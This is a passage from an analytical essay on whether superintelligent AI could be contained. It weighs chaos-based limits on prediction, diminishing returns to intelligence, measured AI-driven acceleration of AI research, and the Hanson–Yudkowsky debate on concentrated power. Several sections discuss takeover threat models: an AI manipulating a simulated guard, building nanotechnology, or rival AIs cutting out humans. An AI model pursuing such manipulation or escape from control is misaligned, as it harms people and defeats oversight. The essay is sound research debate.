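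Heninger treats the size of an atom as the smallest error that quantum mechanics allows in a pinball's position. Because a pinball is so heavy, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle permits a much smaller error, about ten million times smaller than an atom if the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second. By the same formula, that would add only about ten bounces to the number that can be predicted. His conclusion needs a larger number of bounces but is otherwise sound, and no amount of intelligence would change it.

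Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos puts a "low ceiling" on some skills. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better, and neither people nor a superintelligence could predict a long run of bounces. But people play chess far from perfectly, so machines can improve on them. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be far ahead of people at some task should therefore check whether the task is like chess in this respect.

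### Whether chaos protects people from manipulation

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the idea to the human brain. Single neurons, small networks of them and the nerve cells in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some conditions. When they do, an error typically grows by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. If that took half a second, an error could grow almost 500-million-fold in ten seconds.

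If errors on that scale reached a person's decisions, even a perfect copy of the brain would soon stop matching the original. In that case, an AI could not try a thousand sentences on a simulated guard and use the best one on the real guard. AI Impacts considers it ridiculous to imagine that an AI could slightly change a listener's tone of voice with a remark, and so set off a planned chain of events that ended with factories of deadly nanomachines. Too many events in that chain would be unpredictable.

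This is a strong argument against very long, precise schemes. It is much weaker against manipulation in general, partly because Heninger and Johnson don't know whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. People keep appointments, repeat habits and answer to their names, so a lot of their behaviour is predictable. AI Impacts also concedes that statistics about behaviour may be predictable even when a particular response is not.

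Swindlers can deceive people without a model of anyone's neurons. They need a story that works on some people, and they can change it while they watch the victim's face. If a message had a one percent chance of persuading each reader, independently of the others, it would persuade at least one of 500 readers more than 99 percent of the time. AI Impacts suggested checking its argument against the most effective brainwashing that people do to each other, but had not done so. Experiments on AI persuasion now provide a more direct check.

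### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger's own description of expert pinball provides the basis for the main reply. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the disks, where they can't tell what will happen. A LessWrong commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought that this description undermined the argument. The 12-bounce limit applies to prediction and implies nothing about the highest possible score. According to a remark quoted in the same discussion, professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

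The commenter gave other examples of people controlling what they can't forecast. The plasma in a fusion reactor would disperse in milliseconds if left alone, but fast controllers hold it in place. An upside-down pendulum stays upright if its pivot vibrates quickly enough. A robot with a high-speed camera can win at rock-paper-scissors by watching the opponent's hand, without any theory of what the opponent will choose. Speed or a stronger push can make up for poor prediction. A player who only cared about the score could open the machine and change it. The commenter compared Heninger's argument to the claim that NP-hardness makes AI harmless.

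The arithmetic of the simplified game supports this reply. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and knew its position to a tenth of a millimetre, the error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk. The player could then measure again and correct it, so they would only need to predict one bounce ahead.

In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's article, however, one participant pointed out that a chaotic system stops doing what an agent wants once the agent loses contact with it. Other people with faster feedback can also undo a distant agent's influence. Chaos therefore makes a single intervention much less useful than continuing access, although Heninger was wrong to conclude that nobody can do consistently well without a forecast. An AI that could send one message and then had to wait a year would have little control over the result, while one that talked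 to the same people every day could keep correcting its course. Its makers can limit how long that contact lasts.

### What hurricane forecasts show

Weather is chaotic, and forecasters have measured their errors for decades. Detailed simulations of the atmosphere are useful for several days, but after about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season.

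In August 2026 Google DeepMind released an AI model for tropical cyclones. Traditional models calculate the weather from equations for the movement of air and heat, whereas DeepMind's model learned from records of past weather. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model can give an extra day of warning. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reported that its three-day forecasts are, on average, about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

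The model has also done well in use. Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that through early September it predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days. Before Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle in October, conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the right stretch of coast from the start, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. One storm is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with the season's averages.

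An extra day of warning is a large gain for anyone deciding whether to evacuate a city. Forecasters had kept improving despite chaos, because some of their errors came from imperfect models rather than the atmosphere's sensitivity to small differences. Even with skill, supercomputers and decades of feedback, they were still some way short of the limit on how well they could predict, and people in fields with less feedback may be further from theirs.

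The gain from two days to three is also modest, which fits Heninger's argument. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest swirls of air grow fastest, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. On that view, detailed forecasts can reach only about two weeks ahead, and no machine will tell a farmer in March whether it will rain on a particular afternoon in June, though the farmer can still build a greenhouse to keep the rain off.

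### Limits that matter on Earth

Yudkowsky complains that when people hear something is bounded, they assume the bound must be a familiar size. Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* calls this mistake "Bounded, therefore harmless" and illustrates it with his example of a supernova. The page's other versions of the fallacy include the arguments that a supernova is safe because temperature rises continuously, or because nobody can define exactly when something becomes "super" hot.

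Anyone who concludes that superintelligence is safe because it can't exceed the speed of light commits this fallacy. But pointing out the fallacy doesn't rebut a critic who calculates where a particular limit lies, as Heninger did with the pinball, and it doesn't show that the limits on AI are far above human ability. Astronomers know that a supernova would be deadly because they have measured the energy of many supernovae. A defender of uncontainability needs comparable evidence about the task in question.

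Several of the best-established physical limits would still allow a machine to do enormous damage. Light could circle the Earth in about an eighth of a second, so its speed would hardly delay a machine competing with people. The Earth receives several thousand times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses, so energy use could grow a great deal before reaching that limit.

Other limits apply at an ordinary human scale. Nobody can forecast a particular day's weather months ahead, find a well-chosen encryption key by guessing, or learn a fact about the body from data that don't depend on that fact. Research that requires new experiments takes at least as long as the experiments. These limits make some frightening stories implausible, especially those in which a machine thinks for an afternoon and then carries out a long plan without needing to check the results.

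Physical and informational limits reduce uncontainability, because people can use them to rule out a strategy without thinking of everything else an agent might do. Someone who relies on a limit still has to check that it applies to what the agent can reach. For example, an AI without biological data or instruments could not learn how a new protein behaves in living tissue, but that protection ends when its owners connect it to a laboratory, which they have good commercial reasons to do.

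## Diminishing returns to greater intelligence

Extra intelligence might bring very little benefit long before a mind came near any physical limit. If each gain added less than the one before, a machine much smarter than people could have options only slightly better than theirs, and people could imagine most of those options in advance. Critics usually make this point against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever smarter machines. Chollet and the philosopher David Thorstad both do so, and neither discusses uncontainability.

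Each increase in intelligence could add less to what a machine can achieve, or intelligence could grow more slowly as it increases. Uncontainability depends on what the machine can achieve, because one that took a century to far surpass humans would end up with as many unforeseen options as one that took a week. Slow growth would still help people by giving them time to study each stage before the next.

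### What exceptional people achieve

In a passage from his 2017 essay quoted in MIRI's reply, Chollet wrote that if brains determined how well people solve problems, those with extraordinary IQs would solve problems "previously thought unsolvable" and take over the world, which they don't do in practice. In an interview published as AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said that even very smart people are not limited by their brains. He said Einstein became Einstein because a genius encountered a big problem at the right time, and that otherwise he might have stayed a patent clerk. Chollet thinks many people alive today are in that position.

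Yudkowsky replied that people are too alike for this to show much. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, and he could not have had much mental machinery that others lack. If an ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to build on. Complex machinery therefore has to be common to the whole species, and Yudkowsky describes humans as "one tiny little dot" among possible minds.

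Yudkowsky is right that geniuses are poor evidence about minds far outside the human range. Einstein would look roughly the same to us whether a brain 100 times larger would be enormously powerful or only a little better. For the same reason, geniuses are also poor evidence for large returns. Yudkowsky points out that, within the human range, the mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, though his brain was less than twice the size. That suggests small differences between brains can matter a great deal in science, but Chollet could answer that von Neumann also had unusual opportunities.

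Chollet's point about the patent clerk applies less well to machines. One person has one career and may never come across the right problem, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a program and give each a different problem. The copies would still need money, equipment and people's cooperation, which exceptional people also often lack.

### More effort for the same progress

Chollet's other main argument is about science, which he considers the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Science produced computers and the internet, which both speed up science. Yet he thinks scientific progress has been roughly linear while the resources behind it have grown exponentially. In his essay, he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In the AI Podcast Clips interview, he cited work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance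 of past discoveries and found no upward trend over the past century or so.

He explains this by "exponential friction". The first people in a field make the easy discoveries. Their successors have to learn more before they can contribute, spend more time keeping up with one another, and buy costlier equipment. He calls this an intuition, not a proof. He also suggests that scientists' spending adjusts to keep progress linear because people expect linear progress. If so, the straight line partly reflects how much society chooses to spend and would be a poor guide to what happens when thinking suddenly requires few resources.

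Thorstad (2024) gives firmer numbers in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years (Moore's law), but this took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

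Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and a better angler would face the same depleted pond. A machine might keep a whole field in mind more easily than people do, but it could not make the remaining ideas less obscure. He adds that a single slow step can hold up everything else. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible, but that its supporters have not given the strong evidence such an unusual claim needs.

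Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies, and would not expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. Bureaucracy may explain part of the fall in approved drugs, because the United States has required proof that a drug works since 1962, but it explains much less about transistors, which no regulator has to approve.

### What the growth equation shows

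One equation can express both sides' positions, d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*k*, where *I* is a machine's intelligence, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly current intelligence affects the speed of further improvement. If *I* starts at 1, the initial growth rate is the same for every *k*.

| *k* | Formula for *I* | *I* at *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2*t*) | 4.6 |
| 0 | 1 + *t* | 11 |
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 36 |
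| 0.9 | (1 + *t*/10)^10 | 1,024 |
| 1 | e^*t* | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − *t*/10)^10 | becomes infinite at *t* = 10 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | became infinite at *t* = 1 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so for *k* above 1 the equation must stop applying at some point. Thorstad recalls a model from 1960 in which the world's population, growing in this way, would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed decades ago. A defender of the explosion needs the equation to hold until machines are far ahead of people, but not after that.

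The result is also extremely sensitive to *k*. A *k* of 0.9 gives a thousandfold gain, while 1.1 gives an infinite one, and no historical record of discovery is precise enough to distinguish between these values.

One way to estimate *k* is from the progress that outside researchers make with steady effort. If that progress follows dI/dt = I^*m*, and the machine then takes over the research with effort proportional to its own intelligence, the right-hand side gains another factor of *I*, so *k* = *m* + 1. An explosion therefore requires *m* to be above zero, which means that progress must accelerate even when outside effort is steady.

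According to Thorstad, Nick Bostrom arrived at *k* = 2 by supposing that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which makes *m* equal to 1. On that assumption, once the machine supplies the effort, intelligence would approach infinity within another eighteen months. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since research on chips rose eighteenfold, and says the corrected figures would not support even exponential growth.

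The correction does much less than that by itself. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. By the end, a doubling took eighteen times as much research as at the start, but each added transistor took about 1/165,000 as much. If *I* were the number of transistors and a machine's research effort were proportional to *I*, *k* would be about 1.8. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his further claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware.

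He gives two arguments for this. The first is that the best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. The second is based on a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves.

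However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, so a rating that rises linearly means odds that grow exponentially against a fixed opponent. The results in the table also depend on the scale. A machine with *k* = 1 reaches 22,000 at *t* = 10. The same machine reaches 11 and has *k* = 0 if it is measured by 1 plus the natural logarithm of *I* instead.

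So *k* has no definite value until people agree on what *I* measures. For uncontainability, the relevant measure would be power in the world or, better, the share of an agent's options that people fail to foresee. Nobody has a scale for either. Thorstad can reasonably ask supporters of an intelligence explosion for a measure on which intelligence both grows fast and brings great power. But critics who call progress linear should also justify their choice of scale.

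A similar problem affects an earlier argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation takes equally long, that gives *k* = 1. Chalmers's evidence was that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough to produce a computer instead of nothing. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such machines. If so, greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

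The equation also leaves out the length of a unit of time. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because some were released late. With the same factor and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, a machine with *k* = 0.5 would be alarming if the unit of time were a week, and a machine with *k* = 1 would worry few people if the unit were a century.

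### Economies and brains

Chollet wrote that no complex real-world system keeps growing by a constant factor. Yudkowsky thought world economic output clearly refuted this, and he is right that output has grown roughly exponentially over long periods. But at 3 percent a year, one unit of time in the equation lasts about 33 years, and 22,000-fold growth takes more than three centuries. More people, machines and schooling contributed to this growth along with better ideas, so it is weak evidence of how much one mind would gain by improving itself.

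*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is about these "returns on cognitive reinvestment", lists exponential economic growth as an argument for a milder outcome. Yudkowsky sketches three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain requires exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain equal to their natural logarithm, 6.908, then adding that gain to the work raises the yield only to 6.915, and reinvestment soon achieves nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes to Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. One system races ahead only in an "intelligence explosion".

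Yudkowsky's own case for an intelligence explosion starts from human evolution. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Selection should shift energy between organs until a little more would add about as much to fitness in the brain as in the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy. If further thinking were of little use, brains would shrink and the spare energy would go elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better neural "software" made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

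Hominid evolution is good evidence against the fizzle, at least up to the human level, because hominids became much more capable without a hundredfold increase in brain size. It doesn't give a value for *k*, and Yudkowsky himself says it reveals very little about quantities. Evolution selects for the number of surviving children, which is a poor measure of intelligence or power, and he notes that von Neumann had only one child. He also accepts that the returns may have levelled off in recent evolutionary history, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

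He also thinks the fossil record shows that selection produced linear or slightly accelerating gains in intelligence. That puts *m* at zero or a little above, and *k* at 1 or a little above. But he thinks selection for intelligence was probably growing stronger at the same time. In that case some of the gain came from greater outside pressure, and *m* could be below zero.

Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may also come from language, which lets knowledge build up over generations. A species can cross that threshold only once. Yudkowsky suggests in reply that humans may be only one percent of the way past it, since machines could copy entire skills to one another, but he adds that the first one percent might have brought most of the benefit. He leaves the question open, and no other species has crossed the threshold for comparison.

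### Whether Go stands for other domains

AlphaGo Zero is Yudkowsky's best example of a machine that exceeded the range of human ability. No human could have worked out Go strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players, all within three days, as the program did. This refutes the general rules that no mind can do more than the most capable humans, and that a single agent can't get far beyond what a whole civilisation achieved by hard work.

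Yudkowsky added that he saw no strong reason why a more general program could not surpass the human grasp of science in the same way. He argued that human civilisation also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play". But AlphaGo Zero could practise far faster than a civilisation can. It played about 4.9 million games in those three days, or 19 a second, which was possible because the rules of Go are complete, a computer can apply them perfectly, and every game has a clear winner. A drug company running a thousand month-long tests at a time would need about 400 years to collect as many results.

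A better learner would need fewer results, as people do when they learn Go, but how many fewer depends on the feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research finding that human experts become reliably good only where events follow stable patterns and practice brings quick, clear feedback. Chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges do well. Parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers do badly, even with long experience, because they face a new situation each time or never learn whether they were right. The paper also discusses a 15-year study by Philip Tetlock, in which specialists' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

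Go is therefore quite a good model for mathematics with a proof checker and for much of programming, but a poor one for medicine or politics, where a program can't generate its own correct answers. However, the same paper warns against treating human failure as proof that there is nothing to learn. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern theory, and a program that analysed people's Facebook "likes" judged their personalities slightly better than their friends did. A smarter learner might find patterns in fields where people see none.

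Protein structure falls between the two. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked why an AI could not "crack the protein folding problem", and three years later DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most single proteins it was tested on about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It overtook human experts very quickly, but only after biologists had spent half a century working out by experiment the roughly 170,000 structures it learned from. If its predictions lead to a drug, researchers still have to test that drug in living bodies.

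### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research is the domain that matters most to the growth equation. Its experiments run on computers, so it resembles Go more than medicine does, although large experiments are slow and expensive. Until recently, people could only argue about the returns to AI doing this work, but researchers have begun to measure them.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that he did not claim that the process runs by itself.

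Faisal counts four Gemini 4 releases in the five weeks to 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu gave AI some of the credit for that pace too. But a company can release models more often without making faster progress, so the pace of releases is weak evidence about the returns to greater intelligence.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

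These figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where we would expect fast progress, given what happened in Go.

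Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's result to estimate how much research labour AI is adding. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If compute grows no faster than before and total progress doubles, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raised her estimate to about ten times. She called this estimate very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff had informally reported gains of about twelve times.

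This is the closest thing to a current estimate of returns to AI research effort, and it shows them diminishing sharply. If ten times the labour doubles progress, progress rises as roughly the 0.3 power of labour, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 2,100 times the labour. The exponent comes mostly from Cotra's assumptions, so it is only a rough guide. Progress need not slow, however, because the supply of AI labour may grow faster than the returns fall. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

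Machines could also gain power without getting much smarter. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described a Google DeepMind paper on this possibility in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026). If a company ran 1,000 copies of a human-level AI and the number grew tenfold every year, it would have 100 million after five years. The paper argues that such a population, sharing what it learned and thinking much faster than people, would amount to a superintelligence even if no copy exceeded human level.

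Even if returns to intelligence diminished sharply, AI could still surprise people, but the kind of surprise to expect would be different. A hundred million copies of a human-level mind would search far more options than people can, so they would find many good ones that nobody had thought of. Each copy would reason about as well as a capable person and could probably explain its plan to one. Strong uncontainability would then depend on how quickly the copies discovered new facts, which in most fields outside mathematics and computing depends on how quickly they could run experiments.

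## The objection that no single agent would hold the power

A company that owned all hundred million of those copies would be far more dangerous than one of a hundred companies with a million each, because each of the hundred would have ninety-nine rivals watching it. Hanson has argued since 2008 that power is much more likely to be spread out this way than to end up with one project.

Hanson was arguing against the claim that one mind could become so strong that nothing else in the world could match it. That claim goes further than uncontainability, which he did not discuss, and his argument doesn't count against uncontainability. A beginner at a tournament of grandmasters can't foresee what any of them will play, even though none of them dominates the rest. If Hanson is right, rivals might notice an unforeseen strategy and respond.

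### One project against everyone else

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements secret and use each round of better tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

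The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart failed because his team's work did too little to improve the team's own abilities, and that an AI that could rewrite itself would not have this limitation.

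Such a project has to grow faster than everyone else, not just fast. If it starts with a hundred-thousandth of the world's ability to improve software, it needs about 17 more doublings than the rest of the world to catch up. That takes about 17 months if it doubles every month while everyone else makes no progress. If its discoveries leak and the rest of the world doubles every two months, it takes nearly three years, and if the rest of the world also doubles every month, the project never catches up.

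Hanson argued this point in his 2014 review of Bostrom's book. Better software may well make it easier to write more software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the project, the project gains little on its rivals. If the project keeps its work secret, others can't build on it, but the project also gives up the money it could earn by selling it.

The blacksmith in the same review forges an industry by himself, then carries it into the town square as a weapon and commands everyone to submit. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and takes thousands of people in thousands of places to run. The comparison works well against the idea that superintelligence is a single invention, but is less convincing about who ends up in control. Britain industrialised first and came to rule nearly a quarter of the world's people, though it never came close to ruling everyone, and other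 countries caught up.

### A few big insights or many small ones

By the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson thought the disagreement came down to how much a system's power depends on its "architecture", meaning its basic design, and how much on its "content", meaning the many small, separate parts and the knowledge it accumulates. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

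To get far ahead of everyone else, a project would need many powerful insights about architecture in quick succession. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a project's power would multiply it about a million times, which he thought was nowhere near enough. By his measure, an AI that could take over a world of about ten billion people would have to be about ten billion times as capable as one person, which takes 33 doublings even if it starts at the human level. Yudkowsky pictured some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold. In this scenario, that gain would be enough for the AI to develop nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, which would give it the rest of the power it needed.

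Hanson listed factors that help the winner of a race pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or early wins that make later ones easier. He also listed factors that keep competitors close, including leaks, shared standards, and firms that depend on one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a few more factors.

Hanson also pointed to history, where our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. In his 2023 post *AI Risk, Again*, reprinted in *Our Future*, he wrote that large parts of the world took off together in the human, farming and industrial revolutions. Three cases are very few, and the first fits poorly because the Neanderthals did not share in the takeoff.

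In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs with different designs would each form their own concept of an apple, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He concluded that a new system would usually find it easier to learn everything again than to import another's knowledge. Hanson replied that new technologies tend to settle on standard designs, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements.

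Hanson added that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. This now looks mistaken, because today's models got their broad abilities in much that way. But he also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit large parts of "the vast human content heritage", and developers met this condition by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Much of that writing is available to every laboratory, so it gives none of them a decisive lead.

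In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson called progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large steps, and argued that most innovation is not lumpy. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. Since about 1800, the best locomotives have improved mostly in small steps. He accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a lump, but thought there had been others like it in computing over the previous seventy years. He said examples of single innovations that hugely improved a system could change his mind.

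This is reasonable evidence that no single discovery will make one AI superhuman at everything. It is weaker evidence about how power will be divided, because a small advantage can win a whole market. This can happen when buyers are very sensitive to quality or want to use the same product as everybody else, and both factors are on Hanson's own list.

### Firms and nations as superintelligences

People already live alongside large organisations that can outthink any one person. In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson called these organisations "in effect 'super-intelligences'" and pointed out that people mostly keep them under control. Leaders still use their positions to extract gains, which economists call rents, at the expense of owners, customers or citizens, and some even seize whole countries in coups. But competition between organisations keeps the harm tolerable.

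He expects AI to be harder to control, because it will be faster than people and culturally more distant from them. Even if that made the rents two or four times as large, he thinks people would still have a rich and growing future. Some AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but if each were only a small part of the world, humanity as a whole would be fine.

Hanson is right that people can live safely beside a powerful agent without foreseeing everything it might do. No citizen can list all the options open to an intelligence agency. But some person thought of nearly every plan an organisation makes, so another person can usually understand it. An organisation can often surprise outsiders in the weak sense, but it is much less likely to do so in the strong sense. In a related reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) accepts that large organisations are somewhat superintelligent,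 but argues that success in managing groups of humans is very weak evidence that people could control an AI much smarter than the smartest human.

Barnett and colleagues write that Microsoft would not be easy to shut down, but can't easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to spend time in a similar middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people find and correct problems. They are arguing that power will grow gradually, not that many agents will share it.

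Their example also supports Hanson's argument, because much of the restraint on Microsoft comes from the strength of others, including courts, competitors and customers. Some also comes from Microsoft's own employees, who can resign, leak documents or go to the police. A company that replaced most of its employees with copies of one AI would lose much of that restraint.

Chollet's argument from civilisation is about who creates AI, not who restrains it. In the 2017 essay he wrote that "civilization as a whole" would create superhuman AI, through the work of billions of brains over thousands of years, and concluded that a superhuman AI could no more develop an AI greater than itself than one of us could. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky asked why this should apply to an AI with a larger and faster brain specialised in programming. An AI could build on what civilisation had already learned,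 as every human engineer does. It would therefore not have to make a computer chip alone, starting from sand, which Chollet is right that nobody could do.

An AI might still depend on other people's factories and power stations. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to design its own biological machinery might need very little from the human economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly claims that a superintelligence could build a super-productive economy from scratch. A commenter there objected that an AI becomes much smarter than all the others only after it has got ahead of them, so its superior intelligence can't explain how it got ahead or why its owners failed to notice its early growth.

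This is a good objection. Another commenter answered that the owners could miss the early growth through ordinary carelessness, because companies have no reliable measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that automatically stops training when a model acquires them. If one company did stop, impatient employees might take its discovery to a less careful competitor. Such a leak would be bad for safety, but Hanson expects leaks of this kind to keep rivals close together.

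### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky doubts that the number of agents matters much. He wrote in the MIRI reply that a hundred agents have the same practical consequences as one if, seen from outside, they pursue goals coherently. A village under attack is no safer because the army consists of many soldiers. But this assumes that the hundred agents would act together, which Hanson doubts.

Yudkowsky also argued that many minds combine inefficiently. In 1999 Kasparov, then world champion, played a single game over the internet against thousands of people. Led by four chess masters, they discussed the game in an online forum and voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a brain with a little more talent and practice can defeat thousands of times as much brain matter, presumably because people can share their thoughts only through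 slow, narrow speech. He had made similar comparisons in 2008, writing that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and that ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred can do in a century.

Kasparov's chess match against the World is a good reason not to measure power by adding up people, as Hanson did when he compared an AI with the whole population of the world. It is weaker evidence about contests outside chess. The rules gave each side one move at a time, so the World could not use its numbers to move twice or to act against Kasparov outside the game. Combining their efforts also helped the World's members, most of whom would have lost much sooner on their own. A leading AI would face other leading AIs, so a fairer comparison would be Kasparov against several other grandmasters.

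The match also illustrates one of Hanson's worries about a runaway AI. Thousands of players had trouble coordinating their thinking, and a project more powerful than the rest of the world might have the same trouble on a much larger scale. In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson listed extremely good internal coordination among the things such an AI would need. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers that the difficulty would be tiny compared with a superintelligence's powers, but gives no argument for this. A better reply is that copies of one AI could start with the same goals and knowledge, and could exchange much more than speech. They might still duplicate one another's work or all make the same mistake.

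In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) examined why a team of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification reliably helped, but group chats and mutual criticism did not. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four situations in which people shared resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

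Both studies support Hanson's view that coordination is hard, at least for present systems, but neither is very reassuring. Poor coordination made the teams in the first study less safe, and it might not make a dangerous team less capable. The remedies that worked were simple, so better organisation might soon remove much of the problem. And if one shared agent serves a group better than many separate ones, people have a reason to concentrate power.

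### Whether rivals would protect people

Hanson expects the world to contain many AIs of similar strength. Yudkowsky told him in 2008 that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun one another than that all of them together won't outrun humans. If the AIs placed no value on human life, he wrote, cutting slow and defenceless humans out of the system would be a "trivial coordination problem".

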